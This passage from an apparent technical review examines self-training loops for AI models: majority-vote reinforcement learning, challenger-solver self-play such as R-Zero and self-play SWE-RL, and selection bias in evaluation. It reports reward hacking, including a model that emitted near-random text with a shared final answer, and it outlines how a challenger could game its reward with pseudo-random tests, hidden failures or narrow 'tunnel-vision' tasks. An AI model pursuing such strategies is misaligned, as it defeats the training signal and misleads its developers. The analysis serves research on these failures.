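The closest counterpart to steering in this literature is KITE, a language-model training method from *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026). In each round, KITE generates a large pool of candidate questions and selects a small set that targets the current model's weaknesses. A strong, verified labeller answers them. The next model starts from the original base model and trains on all the verified data so far. Errors in one model's weights therefore don't pass directly to the next, though they can still influence which questions KITE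 selects. Longtail Guidance has no such labeller and relies on the prompt for labels.

### When the model supplies its own labels

In pseudo-labelling, a classifier trains on its own predictions for unlabelled pictures. Suppose it sees a picture of a train and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to car, 0.3 to truck and 0.2 to train. If it trains on its top guess, "car" becomes more likely and the entropy of its prediction falls. If it trains on the full set of probabilities, nothing changes, because the target already equals the prediction. Either way, training on this picture alone can't correct the error. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues studied this problem in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020).

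Steering selects inputs on which the model's predictions have high entropy, and relies on labels from another source to resolve that uncertainty. Self-labelling, by contrast, is a self-fulfilling loop, because training the model on its own predictions lowers their entropy whether or not they are right.

Language-model developers use a version of this based on reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and each solution earns a reward if its final answer matches the most common one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the ideal update gives

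new p / (1 − new p) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous model. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, with the rest scattered. With β = 1, three ideal updates raise the wrong answer to 64%, 83% and 93%, while the right one falls to 4%. Actual training steps are smaller but go in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that the most likely answer ends up with a probability of 1, whether or not it is correct.

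He and colleagues checked this by training a small model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 epochs, rewarding it for confidence. For 22 problems, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

### When training broke down

When a model trains on a whole set of problems, the early results are much better than this theory might suggest. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority-vote rewards to train a mathematics language model, with 16 problems per step and 32 solutions per problem. Its accuracy on separate contest problems roughly doubled, and early on it kept pace with a model trained on correct answers.

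On DAPO, the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of what training with correct answers eventually achieved. It then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned the maximum reward because the reward depended on agreement between answers.

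He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by tuning the training settings, but this only delayed it. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared models from the Qwen and Llama families and also tested self-certainty, a reward for confident predictions.

| Study | Reward | Model | Training problems | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
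| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| He and colleagues | Majority vote, most stable settings | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 17,000 | Collapse at about 1,000 steps |
| He and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 512 or more | Reward rose while correctness fell, within 600 steps |
| He and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 | Stable for 600 steps |
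| Rahman and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1,024 | Improvement in maths and science |
| Rahman and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-3B, on science | 1,024 | Brief gain, then collapse after 500 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Self-certainty | All models tested | 1,024 | Collapse |

The step counts are not directly comparable, because the studies used different batch sizes. The starting model also matters a lot. When He and colleagues used settings meant to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers.

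The type of reward affects how training fails. In the experiments by He and colleagues, rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

Self-labelling is safer with small training sets, apparently because the model can memorise a few answers without changing much else. Training on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong still improved results on other contests.

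### Ways to delay or prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found that stopping training early worked well as a remedy and needed correct answers for only 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 174. Training on the easiest third of the problems significantly delayed the collapse. Steering does the opposite, because it selects inputs on which the model is unsure and its own labels are least reliable. A loop that combined steering with self-labelling, as some language models that write their own problems do, would need an especially good outside check.

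In the third remedy, the original model voted on the answer to every problem in advance, and the team kept the resulting labels fixed. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was similar. The labels came from the same model and contained many errors, but the model could no longer raise its reward by changing what counted as correct.

Other researchers change how the vote works. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the model also answers reworded versions of each problem, and its votes stay about as accurate over training, while the accuracy of ordinary majority voting falls sharply. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same solution can earn a reward in one group of samples and a penalty in another, depending on the other solutions in the group. The researchers average the reward over many possible groups and report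 stable training. Averaging removes this randomness, but if the model usually gives the same wrong answer, averaging only makes the reward for that answer more consistent.

He and colleagues see more promise in rewards based on external checks, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. In their experiment, a model built arithmetic expressions to reach a target number and then judged whether each one was correct. The accuracy of its judgements dropped at around step 200 as the model learned to exploit them, but then recovered, and performance on the task kept rising. Because the model was still judging itself, this is weaker evidence for external checks than a result with a truly external checker would be. It does show that self-checking can work when checking is much easier than solving.

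### Why wrong labels sometimes cancel out

Majority voting can improve a model even though many of the votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They found that a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. The rest came from other problems in the batch, so one wrong label had little effect.

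Wrong labels do matter if they push the model in the same direction. Suppose 64 of the 256 problems in a batch have wrong labels, and each wrong label pushes with a strength of 1. The pushes add up to 64 if they all point the same way, but only to about 8, the square root of 64, if their directions are unrelated.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct rewards in two ways and measuring how closely the resulting update matched the one from correct answers. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they are partly opposite.

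| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by a shared rule based on length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 are due to estimation error. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips on all five models tested. Rahman and colleagues' results with fixed wrong answers are broadly consistent with this. When they replaced up to 30% of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong ones, performance barely changed in most settings.

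This doesn't contradict the collapses, because Wilson and colleagues report on only 20 training steps, which covered 5,120 problems. Shafayat and colleagues' model had worked through at least 6,400 before its accuracy peaked. Even within those 20 steps, rewards based on correct answers raised the accuracy of the majority answer on a standard mathematics test from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote rewards raised it to only 77.2%. Errors also built up from step to step slightly faster than expected by chance.

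For steered pictures, this suggests that the pattern of wrong labels matters more than their number. If the generator occasionally draws an unrelated object, the errors may largely cancel. But if it keeps drawing modern trams when asked for trains, every mislabelled picture pushes the classifier toward the same mistake, and larger batches won't help. Steering could make this worse by concentrating pictures along a boundary the classifier has misplaced. Neither central paper measured this, but the same check of picture labels could show whether the mistakes cluster in a few pairs of classes.

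## Language models that set their own training problems

Majority-vote training still depends on problems that people wrote. Since 2025, several research groups have had language models write the problems too. They reward one model, the challenger, for questions on which another model, the solver, is uncertain, and then train the solver on those questions. This is the closest counterpart in language-model training to uncertainty steering, but labelling is harder because a newly invented question has no trusted answer, while a steered picture can be labelled with the class name in its prompt.

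### The challenger and the solver

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, take the answer from the solver itself. They copy one base model into both roles and then repeat these steps:

1. The challenger writes mathematics questions, with no human examples to imitate.
2. A frozen copy of the solver answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and p is the share of the ten answers that match it.
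3. The challenger earns a reward that is highest when p is one half, minus a penalty if many questions in the batch resemble each other. Five steps of reinforcement learning make high-earning questions more likely.
4. The challenger, now frozen, writes 8,000 questions. The software keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers match the label.
5. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

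Copies of one model therefore do the steering, generating, labelling and learning, and only the tests come from outside. The challenger also changes each round, so its drift can build up, which can't happen to the frozen image generator in Longtail Guidance.

### A reward that peaks where the label is weakest

Before the penalty for repetition, the challenger's reward is

reward = 1 − 2 · |p − ½|.

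An even split is attractive because of how the solver is trained. The training method compares several answers to the same question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If every answer earns the same reward, none is better than average and the solver learns nothing. The variance of the rewards is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.19 at p = 0.75 and zero at p = 1. Huang and colleagues cite a result that links this variance to how much the solver can still learn.

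But in that argument p is the solver's chance of success, while in R-Zero it only measures agreement with the solver's own majority answer. An even split means the solver has a lot to gain from training if the majority answer is right, but training could make it much worse if that answer is wrong.

An even split also makes the label itself unstable. Suppose the solver gives one answer with probability p and a single rival answer the rest of the time, and the software breaks ties at random:

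| p | Challenger's reward | Chance that ten votes pick the first answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

R-Zero rewards the challenger most for questions on which half of the solver's answers match the label, which is the solver's most common answer. If the other half all agree on a different answer, chance decides which one becomes the label. If they are scattered over many values, the vote is much more stable, yet the reward is the same. Entropy would distinguish these cases. The filter also lets through questions on which only three answers out of ten match the label, so the solver is trained on a label that seven of its own answers contradict.

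This method cannot find the solver's confident mistakes, and neither can image steering. If the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times, p is 1, so the challenger gets no reward and the filter discards the question.

The design should protect against collapse better than ordinary majority voting, which cut accuracy from 44.0% to 2.4% in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026). The labels stay fixed during each round of solver training, as in one of the remedies that Shafayat and colleagues tested, and questions with unanimous answers are left out of the next round's training set.

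### Harder questions, worse labels

Huang and colleagues checked the labels by having stronger models answer the same questions. These are their results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters that averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics tests before training:

| Round | Labels correct, according to GPT-4o | Labels correct, according to Gemini | Average mathematics score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
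| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | Not reported | 42% | 46.5 |

The checkers differ by 8 to 14 points, so the labels' true accuracy is uncertain, but the decline is clear either way. One cause is that the questions got harder. By GPT-4o's standard, the solver from round one answered 59% of the first-round questions correctly but only 47% of the third-round questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern on existing benchmarks, where the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions.

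About half of the third-round labels were wrong by Gemini's count, but the solver still improved. Wilson and colleagues' finding that unrelated errors largely cancel may explain this. The improvement is real in the sense that it was measured on problems written by people. R-Zero alone matched the same kind of training on human-labelled problems, which gave a score of 49.0.

Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels alone caused the decline in round four. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round with 71% of its labels correct, while the larger model kept improving with 49% correct. This comparison is weak evidence, because the smaller model's score fell by only 0.2 points in round two. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety or amplifies the model's biases. The paper calls the declines in scores "collapse", which is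 rather strong, since all three model sizes tested still scored well above their starting points after four rounds.

Only part of the gain comes from steering towards uncertainty. Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from an untrained challenger. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 42.6 to 45.0 with the untrained challenger and to 49.9 with the trained one (the paper gives slightly different final scores in different tables). An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.6 to 52.1 with the untrained challenger and to 53.7 with the trained one. The untrained challenger therefore accounted for about a third of the smaller model's gain and two-thirds of the larger one's.

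*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward for questions about real images. The accuracy of each round's new training labels, estimated using another model, fell from 72% to 65% and then 61% over three rounds. Meanwhile, the solver's accuracy on a fixed set of first-round questions rose from 44% after one round to 49% after three. That set covered only 200 images, so the five-point gain is about ten questions, and the answers counted as correct again came from a model.

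VisPlay's scores on established tests rose more, but nearly half of the total gain for the smallest model came from one yes/no test of visual hallucination, where its score rose from 32.8% to 90.5%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the original model was probably losing points for something other than poor vision, such as not answering in the expected form. He, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definitive way to verify the self-generated data.

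### How a challenger can succeed without teaching anything

Correct labels wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a challenger can earn a high reward with questions that teach the solver very little. Wei, Sun and colleagues analyse this weakness in their own method in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026). One model plays both roles in real software projects. As challenger, it inserts a bug and supplies tests that expose it. It then typically makes eight attempts to repair the bug as solver.

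If s is the share of successful repairs, the challenger's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic checks,
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

The reward is highest for bugs that the solver rarely fixes but sometimes does. A challenger that aims too low risks eight failures in a row, which costs it 1.8 compared with what the bottom formula would give at s = 0. If the solver's true chance of fixing a bug is p, eight failures have probability (1 − p)⁸, so

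expected reward = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8 · (1 − p)⁸.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 8 · (1 − p)⁷ = 1, or p ≈ 0.26. Wei and colleagues read the optimum off a graph as "around 0.2", and the curve is fairly flat there. The challenger therefore does best when the solver fails roughly 75% to 80% of the time.

In chess or Go, a player can win only by beating the opponent, so both sides have to keep improving. But a challenger only has to keep the solver at the target success rate, and Wei and colleagues describe two ways to do this without teaching the solver anything.

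The blunter way is to make success random. A challenger that writes the tests could include one that passes 20% of the time whatever the solver does. Requiring the test to give the same result each time it runs on the same code doesn't help much, because the test can compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the solver's code. Even if the tests are fixed, the challenger can hide random failures in the program and scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find them.

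The other way, which Wei and colleagues call the "tunnel-vision" challenger, needs no tampering. The challenger picks one kind of task and adjusts a single measure of difficulty. It might set long multiplications and add digits as the solver improves, or chain several moderately hard tasks together and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver gets each task right 80% of the time, it completes a chain of six 26% of the time. When it reaches 90% per task, a chain of 13 brings the success rate back to about 25%, and at 95% a chain of 26 does the same. The challenger's reward stays near its maximum throughout, while the solver practises one narrow skill that eventually stops improving.

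This analysis is theoretical, and Wei and colleagues note that even a very capable challenger may not discover such strategies if it is unaware of its situation. They did see a milder problem, in which a simple instruction to introduce bugs produced trivial one-line changes. Telling the challenger to remove substantial pieces of code, or to undo changes from the project's history, worked better. With these instructions, the model's success rate rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model also beat one trained on human-written descriptions and tests.

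When Wei and colleagues rewarded the challenger only for valid bugs, without using the solve rate, the results were almost as good. They suspect that the challenger can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from one noisy number. Training on a fixed set of earlier bugs was clearly worse, so fresh tasks mattered, though targeting their difficulty made little difference. Dobhal and Singh had a similar result for images, where choosing by uncertainty barely beat choosing at random.

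### Answers from outside the model

One way to correct the labels is to compute them by running code. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one model write short programs and then reason about them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model must predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python runs the code to produce or check the answer. It also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

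A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on code and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although it had practised no mathematics problems. A sibling model with ordinary instruction training scored 37.0 on mathematics, which makes the gain there less surprising. Some of the improvement may have come from drawing out abilities the model already had.

Running the code prevents a popular wrong answer from becoming the label, but it doesn't determine whether a task is worth learning. The challenger earns 1 minus the solve rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. Its best target is therefore the same as under the reward for bugs. Wei and colleagues point out that tunnel vision applies here too.

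If the solver makes a confident mistake, always giving the same wrong output for a task, the challenger gets no reward for finding that task. But the software keeps every valid task, and the solver trains on it with the correct answer. Training can therefore help correct the mistake if such a task turns up, whereas R-Zero would discard the question.

With outside documents, a model can also set itself problems beyond code. In *SPICE* (2025), the model writes a question based on a web document, then answers it in a second role without seeing the document. Because the label comes from the document, the questions can cover facts that the model would not have thought to ask about. An error in the document would also become an error in the label.

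A third option is a small amount of human data. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, show the challenger up to five human examples each time it writes a question. They also mix human questions into the solver's training and give them extra weight. Their method, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of a dataset of 232,000 questions. They compared average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

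| Method | Outside help | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | No further training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| *SPICE* | Web documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

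The methods that used documents or human examples scored higher than R-Zero at both model sizes. Absolute Zero scored slightly lower than R-Zero despite its reliable labels, but it trained only on code, and none of the nine tests measures coding. The figures for Absolute Zero and *SPICE* come from a different paper than the rest, so differences of about a point mean little.

It's also unclear why the human examples helped. They might have kept the challenger's questions sensible, or the solver might have learned from more correct answers. A model trained on the 2,300 or 11,600 examples alone would help to separate these explanations, but the table doesn't include one. In a related test on the larger model, leaving the challenger untrained lowered R-Few's mathematics average from 71.0 to 68.0, so the human examples were not the only source of the gain.

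### Keeping the questions varied

R-Zero penalizes repetition by grouping questions that share a lot of wording. If a quarter of the batch falls into one group, each question in it loses 0.25 of its reward. Removing the penalty lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8, more than removing the filter did.

Even with the penalty, Yu, Liang and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions became less varied. A measure based on distinct pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It recovered only as the questions became much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder, which Yu, Liang and colleagues attribute mainly to their length. The length and variety of R-Few's questions stayed steady.

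This is a typical Goodhart effect, and it suggests that comparing the wording of questions does little to stop a challenger from setting the same kind of problem repeatedly. The challenger could present the same chain of calculations as a shopping trip, a train timetable or a recipe. It would be better to compare the skills that the questions require, but someone has to decide what counts as a different skill.

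### Diagnosing weaknesses and changing the judge

Some newer designs target weaknesses more specific than general uncertainty. Wei and colleagues turn the solver's failed repairs into new bugs for it to fix. These repairs have already failed the tests, so the method can use mistakes the solver made confidently. They do this only once per bug to limit overlap with existing bugs.

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds on R-Zero to train models to examine images with tools. It calls the solver's uncertainty an "often unreliable proxy" for learning to use tools, because a question can confuse the solver without requiring a tool. The right training signal therefore depends on the skill the team wants to improve.

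Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, remove challenger training altogether. A frozen language model writes questions and then rewrites them, and the software keeps a rewrite if the solver finds it more uncertain. It sometimes keeps a less uncertain one too, with a probability that shrinks as the drop in reward grows. The ideal version produces questions in proportion to

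(frequency in the frozen model) · e^(reward / β),

where a smaller β means stronger steering. This is the same formula as Deliberate Practice's ideal sampler, with a guidance weight of 1/β and a different uncertainty score. At β = 0.5, the sampler would boost an evenly split question about 7.4 times as much as one with unanimous answers. The practical version only approximates this, because it ignores how likely the frozen model is to propose each rewrite.

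The method was competitive with R-Zero on mathematics and took 52% to 61% less time, though two of the three R-Zero runs used larger pools of questions, which may explain part of the difference. The solver still produces its own training labels, and this limits what it can learn. Deng and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, training moves the accuracy of single answers towards the accuracy of the original model's majority vote. Their proof doesn't cover learning answers that the original model could not produce.

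*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves with the challenger and the solver. A judge could help with tasks such as creative writing, which Huang and colleagues consider difficult for R-Zero because there is no single correct answer. But if the judge learns from the same model's outputs, it may make the same mistakes as the solver, much as Waymo's Driver and Critic could inherit the same error.

### The loops compared

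The table compares the main loops by what the model supplies. "Possible" marks a failure that follows from the design but that the studies discussed here did not measure.

| Loop | What the model supplies | What stays external | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active learning | Search direction | Real examples and human labels | Misses confident mistakes; the selection may not suit another model |
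| Longtail Guidance | Search direction | Frozen image generator, labels from prompts, real training photographs | Accuracy falls if steering is too strong; possible: mislabelled pictures |
| Deliberate Practice | Search direction | Frozen image generator, labels from prompts, real validation photographs | Accuracy falls if steering is too strong; possible: no real training photographs to correct wrong labels |
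| Generator trained on its own output | Samples | Nothing, unless the team keeps or adds real data | Rare content disappears |
| Training against a reward model | Samples | Human comparisons | The reward rises while true quality stalls or falls |
| Pseudo-labelling | Labels | Real inputs | Mistakes become more confident |
| Majority-vote training | Labels and rewards | Problems written by people | The same answer to almost every problem |
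| KITE | Search direction | Strong, verified labeller | Possible: overlooks some weaknesses |
| R-Zero and VisPlay | Tasks, labels and rewards | Nothing for R-Zero; real images for VisPlay | Labels get worse; R-Zero's questions become repetitive or padded |
| Direct Self-Evolving Optimization | Search direction, labels and rewards | Frozen question writer | Possible: settles on the original model's majority answers |
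| Absolute Zero | Tasks | Answers checked by Python | Possible: correct but narrow tasks |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Tasks and tests | Real software projects and test runs | Trivial bugs; possible: tunnel vision |
| *SPICE* | Tasks | Web documents that contain the answers | Possible: errors copied from documents |
| R-Few | Tasks and most labels | A small set of human examples | Possible: wrong labels on the model's own questions |

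## Apparent gains on examples the model itself selected

All of these loops collect examples that a model got wrong or was unsure about. When tested on the same examples after training, the successor will usually get more of them right than the original model did, even if the training did nothing, because some of the original failures were due to chance.

### An unchanged model that seems to improve

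Suppose a model's answers are partly random. On 500 of 1,000 questions it is right 90% of the time, and on the other 500 it is right 50% of the time, so its true average is 70%. A team asks every question once, keeps the ones the model got wrong, and asks those again without changing the model.

| Chance of a right answer | Questions | Wrong the first time | Of those, right the second time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
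| 90% | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 170 |

On the 300 questions the team kept, the score rises from 0 to 57%, although the model's true average is still 70%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For the same reason, the score on the 700 questions the model passed falls from 100% to about 76%.

In general, let p be the chance of a right answer on a question and m the average of p over all questions. Keeping the failures selects questions in proportion to 1 − p, so

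expected score on the second try = average of p(1 − p) / (1 − m).

In the example this is 0.17 / 0.30, or 57%. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, p is 0 or 1 for every question and the false gain disappears. If its answers vary, requiring several failures hardly helps. After two failures in a row, the unchanged model would still get 52% of the remaining questions right on a third try.

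A better remedy is to test the old model again on the selected questions and ignore its first result, which was used to select them. If the successor scores 60% on the 300 questions and the old model scores 57% on its second try, training raised the score by about 3 points, not 60.

### Where the randomness comes from

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the resulting variance prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The average of p(1 − p) in the formula is the prediction noise. When comparing pairs of language models, Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise.

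Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise, and comparing two models question by question reduces data noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a model that gets half of them right needs a lead of about 11 points for statistical significance without either technique, and 2 to 4 points with both.

An image classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same picture, but retraining it can change that answer because the starting weights, the order of the data and the alterations made to the training pictures are random. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. The classifier got one test picture right in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%.

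Jordan's figures also give the size of the false gain. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the spread between runs implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.021. Dividing this by the error rate of 0.056 shows that a classifier retrained with a different seed would correct about 38% of its predecessor's mistakes on the test set and make about as many new ones. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) likewise found that identical training runs disagree more often on pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Longtail Guidance and Deliberate Practice continue training the same classifier instead of starting again, so the effect between their rounds could be smaller.

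The false gain can also be small for language models. In the control condition of *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of self-correction in small models, each model was told that its answer was wrong and asked for another. Accuracy rose by only 2.45% on average. A team therefore has to measure the false gain for its own model and questions.

### Tests built from past failures

Some teams test each new version of a model on a set of past failures. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system for improving small language models in production that pairs such a set with a "regression set" of cases the model passed. The regression set is between 30% and 100% as large as the failure set.

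The second set is needed because a test made of past failures can't show what a model has lost. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports on a small model trained on medical questions and then tested on four other tasks. On those tasks, 3.61% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 3.56% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 0.05 points. A test made of old failures would have shown only the 3.61% that improved.

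Selection still distorts a combined test unless it includes failures and passes in their original proportions. In the 1,000-question example, a team might test on all 300 failures and 300 of the passes. If it asked each question again, the score would rise from 50% to about 66% even though the model had not changed. The two distortions would cancel only if the team used 300 failures and 700 passes.

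Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found this two-sided pattern between real model versions, using ten answers to each of 2,000 questions. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall. Among the questions that Llama 3 got right at most twice in ten tries, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among those it got right at least eight times, 105 got worse and none improved.

Cacioli attributes these directions to regression towards the middle. Some of the pattern comes from the analysis itself, which excluded questions that both versions always got wrong or always got right, so any remaining question that Llama 3 always failed must have improved. But some of the changes look real, since physics got worse while law, psychology and economics improved, and regression alone wouldn't favour particular subjects.

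The distortion can be larger when software searches for the hardest version of a question. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) rewrites test questions to make them harder without changing the correct answer. It makes up to 44 rewrites of each question, scores each one on ten answers from the model under test, and keeps the one with the lowest score above zero. If several rewrites tie, it keeps the one with the most varied answers.

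If all 44 rewrites had a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest would score about 37% by chance, and it would score about 70% if the model answered it afresh. Real rewrites differ in difficulty, so luck would explain only part of a low score. Kumaran and colleagues report lower accuracy on 52.4% of the original questions, compared with about 13% for methods that make a single rewrite. A fair comparison needs fresh answers to the selected rewrites, because a method that makes a single rewrite has only one chance of an unlucky score.

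### The error curves in Deliberate Practice

Deliberate Practice tested earlier checkpoints (saved versions of the classifier) on pictures that a later checkpoint got wrong when those pictures were added to the training set. The earlier checkpoints made fewer errors on them. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues conclude that a picture's difficulty changes during training, which they see as a reason to keep generating new pictures instead of selecting hard ones once.

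Selection alone would produce the same pattern. Suppose no picture ever becomes easier or harder, and each checkpoint makes random mistakes with the same probabilities as in the 1,000-question example. The pictures that one checkpoint gets wrong would then have an error rate of 100% at that checkpoint and 43% at every other one, earlier or later. The error rate peaks at the selecting checkpoint because only the pictures it got wrong were selected.

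Neighbouring checkpoints tend to make similar mistakes, so in real training the error would probably rise and fall gradually around the peak, which would look even more like a change in difficulty. Steering adds to the effect because the generator made these pictures to raise the entropy of the current checkpoint in particular.

An independently trained classifier could help separate the two explanations:

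1. Train a second classifier with the same recipe and a different seed. It steers its own new pictures and never trains on those made for the first classifier.
2. Save checkpoints of both classifiers at the same stages of training.
3. Take the pictures that the first classifier got wrong when they joined its training set, and measure the second classifier's error on them before, at and after that stage.

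The second classifier's error should peak at the same stage of training if such pictures really become hard then, but not if selection created the peak. Averaging over several such classifiers would make the curve less noisy.

The first classifier's decision boundary might also have shifted in a way the second one's did not. To check, researchers could keep half of the selected pictures out of the first classifier's training and measure its error on them at the next few checkpoints. If the error dropped back, the mistakes were momentary, but if it stayed high, the boundary had shifted.

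Which examples are hard for the model may still change during training. When Askari-Hemmat and colleagues prompted for a school bus, the steered pictures had odd colours early in training and unusual shapes and viewpoints later. This observation doesn't depend on the error curves, but it is based on a selection of example pictures.

### Why a falling signal is weak evidence

Regression to the mean affects the steering signal too. A high entropy reading comes partly from the picture and partly from the particular version of the classifier. If each part accounts for half of the variance, pictures whose entropy is 0.4 above average under one classifier will be only about 0.2 above average under a retrained one.

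Training on the pictures then further lowers the entropy of the model's predictions on them, even if the labels are wrong, as with the modern trams. Confidence can also rise without any answer changing. Suppose a classifier assigns 0.5 to car, 0.3 to truck and 0.2 to train, and training triples the raw scores behind those probabilities. The answer is still "car", but the probabilities become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, and the entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.64.

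In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) observed something close to this in a small language model. They had it answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the process five times. The entropy of its generated answers fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7%. Accuracy on the fifth of answers it was most confident about fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

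Sumit and colleagues traced most of the drop in entropy to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a sampling setting that excludes unlikely words. When they removed both in a single run, entropy stayed flat. Their model learned from its own answers, whereas steered pictures get their labels from the prompt, so the effect may differ in size for pictures. But repetition is common in image training. In Longtail Guidance, the earliest synthetic pictures stay in the training set for dozens of epochs.

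Training can also drive disagreement between models to zero without reducing their epistemic uncertainty, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Young gives an example with two kinds of input. Each input of the first kind is labelled by its own coin flip, while a single hidden coin flip decides the label of every input of the second kind. The training data contain only the first kind, so the best prediction for the second kind stays at 50% however much of that data the models see. If every model in an ensemble learns to make that prediction, their disagreement is zero, but the epistemic uncertainty is still at its maximum of 0.69. One labelled example of the second kind would remove that uncertainty.

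Kirsch and *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) both report less disagreement between larger models. A larger successor could therefore show less disagreement than its predecessor even if the steered data had no effect.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) provides the best counterevidence. Language models trained only to lower their entropy became more accurate on mathematics and science tests across several model families, and confidence and accuracy were highly correlated during training. Some of the largest gains came from models that had started with near-zero accuracy because they followed instructions poorly. Falling entropy can evidently accompany real improvement, but confirming this in a given case requires correct labels.

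### Statistical bias and overfitting bias

An average over selected examples can be misleading even when their labels are correct. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) distinguish two reasons for this in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*.

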